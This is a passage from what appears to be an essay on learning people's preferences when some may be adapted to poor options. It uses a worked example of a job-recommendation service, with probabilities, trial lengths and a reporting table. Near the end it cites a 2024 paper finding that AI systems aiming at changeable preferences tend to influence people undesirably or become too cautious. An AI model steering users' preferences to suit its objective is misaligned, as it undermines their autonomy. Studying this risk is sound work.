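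*Giving it less weight* means the service has to give the remaining weight to something else. Suppose it averages her own value for office work, 0, with the 2.4 that office work is worth to women elsewhere. As long as her own value gets more than 42 per cent of the weight, home work stays her top recommendation. Below that, office work comes first, and the service has in effect replaced her judgement with other women's. The problem is worse when a company adds up many users' preferences to decide what to offer. If each of the 400 flagged women counts for half as much as other users, 240 of them lose influence because of a mistake, and the other 160 because they once had too few options.

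*Staying uncertain* means storing both values, 0 and 2.4, with their probabilities. This makes no difference if the service acts on the average, because 0.96 is below 1.39 and it would show her only home jobs. The uncertainty has to affect what the service does, for instance by keeping office jobs on her list and ruling out any step she can't reverse. The service can also use the probabilities to estimate the value of more information. If it could find out for certain which women had adapted, and the women then took the job that suited them, the average gain would be 0.4 × 1.01, or about 0.40 per flagged woman per month.

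*Asking again* helps only if the second test makes different mistakes. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a second flag raises the chance that the preference is adapted from 40 to 64 per cent, and no flag lowers it to 16 per cent. If the service repeats the same question, the woman may give the same answer for the same reason, and the chance stays near 40 per cent.

A second question is more useful if it covers something different from the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. The woman may think the office job is the better job and still prefer to work at home, perhaps because of her mother's health. *Constructive Alignment* adds that preferences have layers that cover different lengths of time, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. She might want to work at home this year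 and eventually have an office career.

The service should also decide in advance how many times it will ask. A woman with a settled preference who picks the office 20 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of picking it at least once in five tries. If the service stopped asking as soon as she picked the office, it would wrongly conclude that most such women prefer office work.

*Widening her real options* means getting an office to hold a place for her, arranging transport if she needs it, and letting her keep her home job. She then decides for herself. If the flag was wrong, she can refuse and lose only a little time. She may also refuse at first even if the flag was right, so the office has to keep the place open.

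A trial should also run for at least eight months, because at the rate of change assumed above, an adapted woman would still slightly prefer home work after six months in the office. A woman with a settled preference who stayed for all eight months would lose about 11 units, though she could leave sooner. An adapted woman who stayed for ten years would gain about 100 units, even after counting the months she spends getting used to the work. This difference is a good reason to offer trials widely, but a weaker reason to press anyone into one, because that gain depends on the assumption that her tastes will change.

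Widening options also means the service doesn't need to decide which women have adapted. It can offer places to everyone in the district, including the 40 women with adapted preferences whom the test missed. Flags can then help the service decide where to open places first, and errors about individual women matter less for that decision. The main drawback is the expense of providing the jobs. Relatives who want the money may also pressure a woman to take a job, so the service should let her refuse privately.

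All of these responses carry some risk. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each either tends to let the system influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious. The paper also finds that how far ahead a system plans may partly limit such influence. In the office example, a service judged on the first six months would have no reason to persuade the woman to move, because working in the office would still be worth less to her than working from home. But it would also have no reason to offer her a useful trial.

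For the woman in the example, the service should probably keep recommending home jobs, record that it is unsure about office work, and hold a real office place open for her. It should not use her refusals to decide what other women see.

### What to report

Whoever uses the result needs to know more than whether the test flagged her. The company should state how it intends to use the result, since a preference can be reliable for choosing her next job but not for planning jobs in her district. It should then record at least the following, as specifically as in the example.

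| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Which alternatives | A data-entry job in a named office at 25 per cent more pay, with her home job held open for a year. She could also choose no paid work. |
| Which facts | We told her that the risk of a bad outcome is 10 per cent and that the office often pays late. She put the risk at 50 per cent before and 15 per cent after. |
| Which assumptions | 20 per cent of preferences like hers are adapted. The test catches 80 per cent of those and flags 30 per cent of the rest. |
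| How far the verdict changes | The chance that her preference is adapted is 40 per cent. It is 12 per cent if the base rate is 5 per cent, and 73 per cent if the base rate is 50. |
| Whether we told her, and how she could contest it | We told her on 3 May and showed her this record. She disagreed, and a reviewer who earns nothing from placements removed the flag. |

The fourth entry should also cover the learner's other assumptions, such as fixed tastes and choices unaffected by habit, if changing them would change the verdict. If the range runs from 12 to 73 per cent, the company should not report only the 40 per cent figure.

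Letting women contest a flag can make the remaining flags more accurate, but only if women with settled preferences contest more often or more successfully than women with adapted ones. Suppose the reviewer removes 60 per cent of the mistaken flags and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Then 128 of the remaining 224 flags are correct, which raises the share from 40 to 57 per cent. But a woman with an adapted preference also sincerely prefers home work, and may object just as firmly. If the reviewer removes the same share of flags from both groups, the figure stays at 40 per cent.

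Women should be able to contest a flag even then, because they may know things that the company doesn't. One might point out that the office had offered her a job three years ago, or that she left office work in another town because she disliked it. The reviewer should check such facts and correct the record. The company must not count her objection as further evidence that she has adapted, because then nothing she said could get the flag removed.
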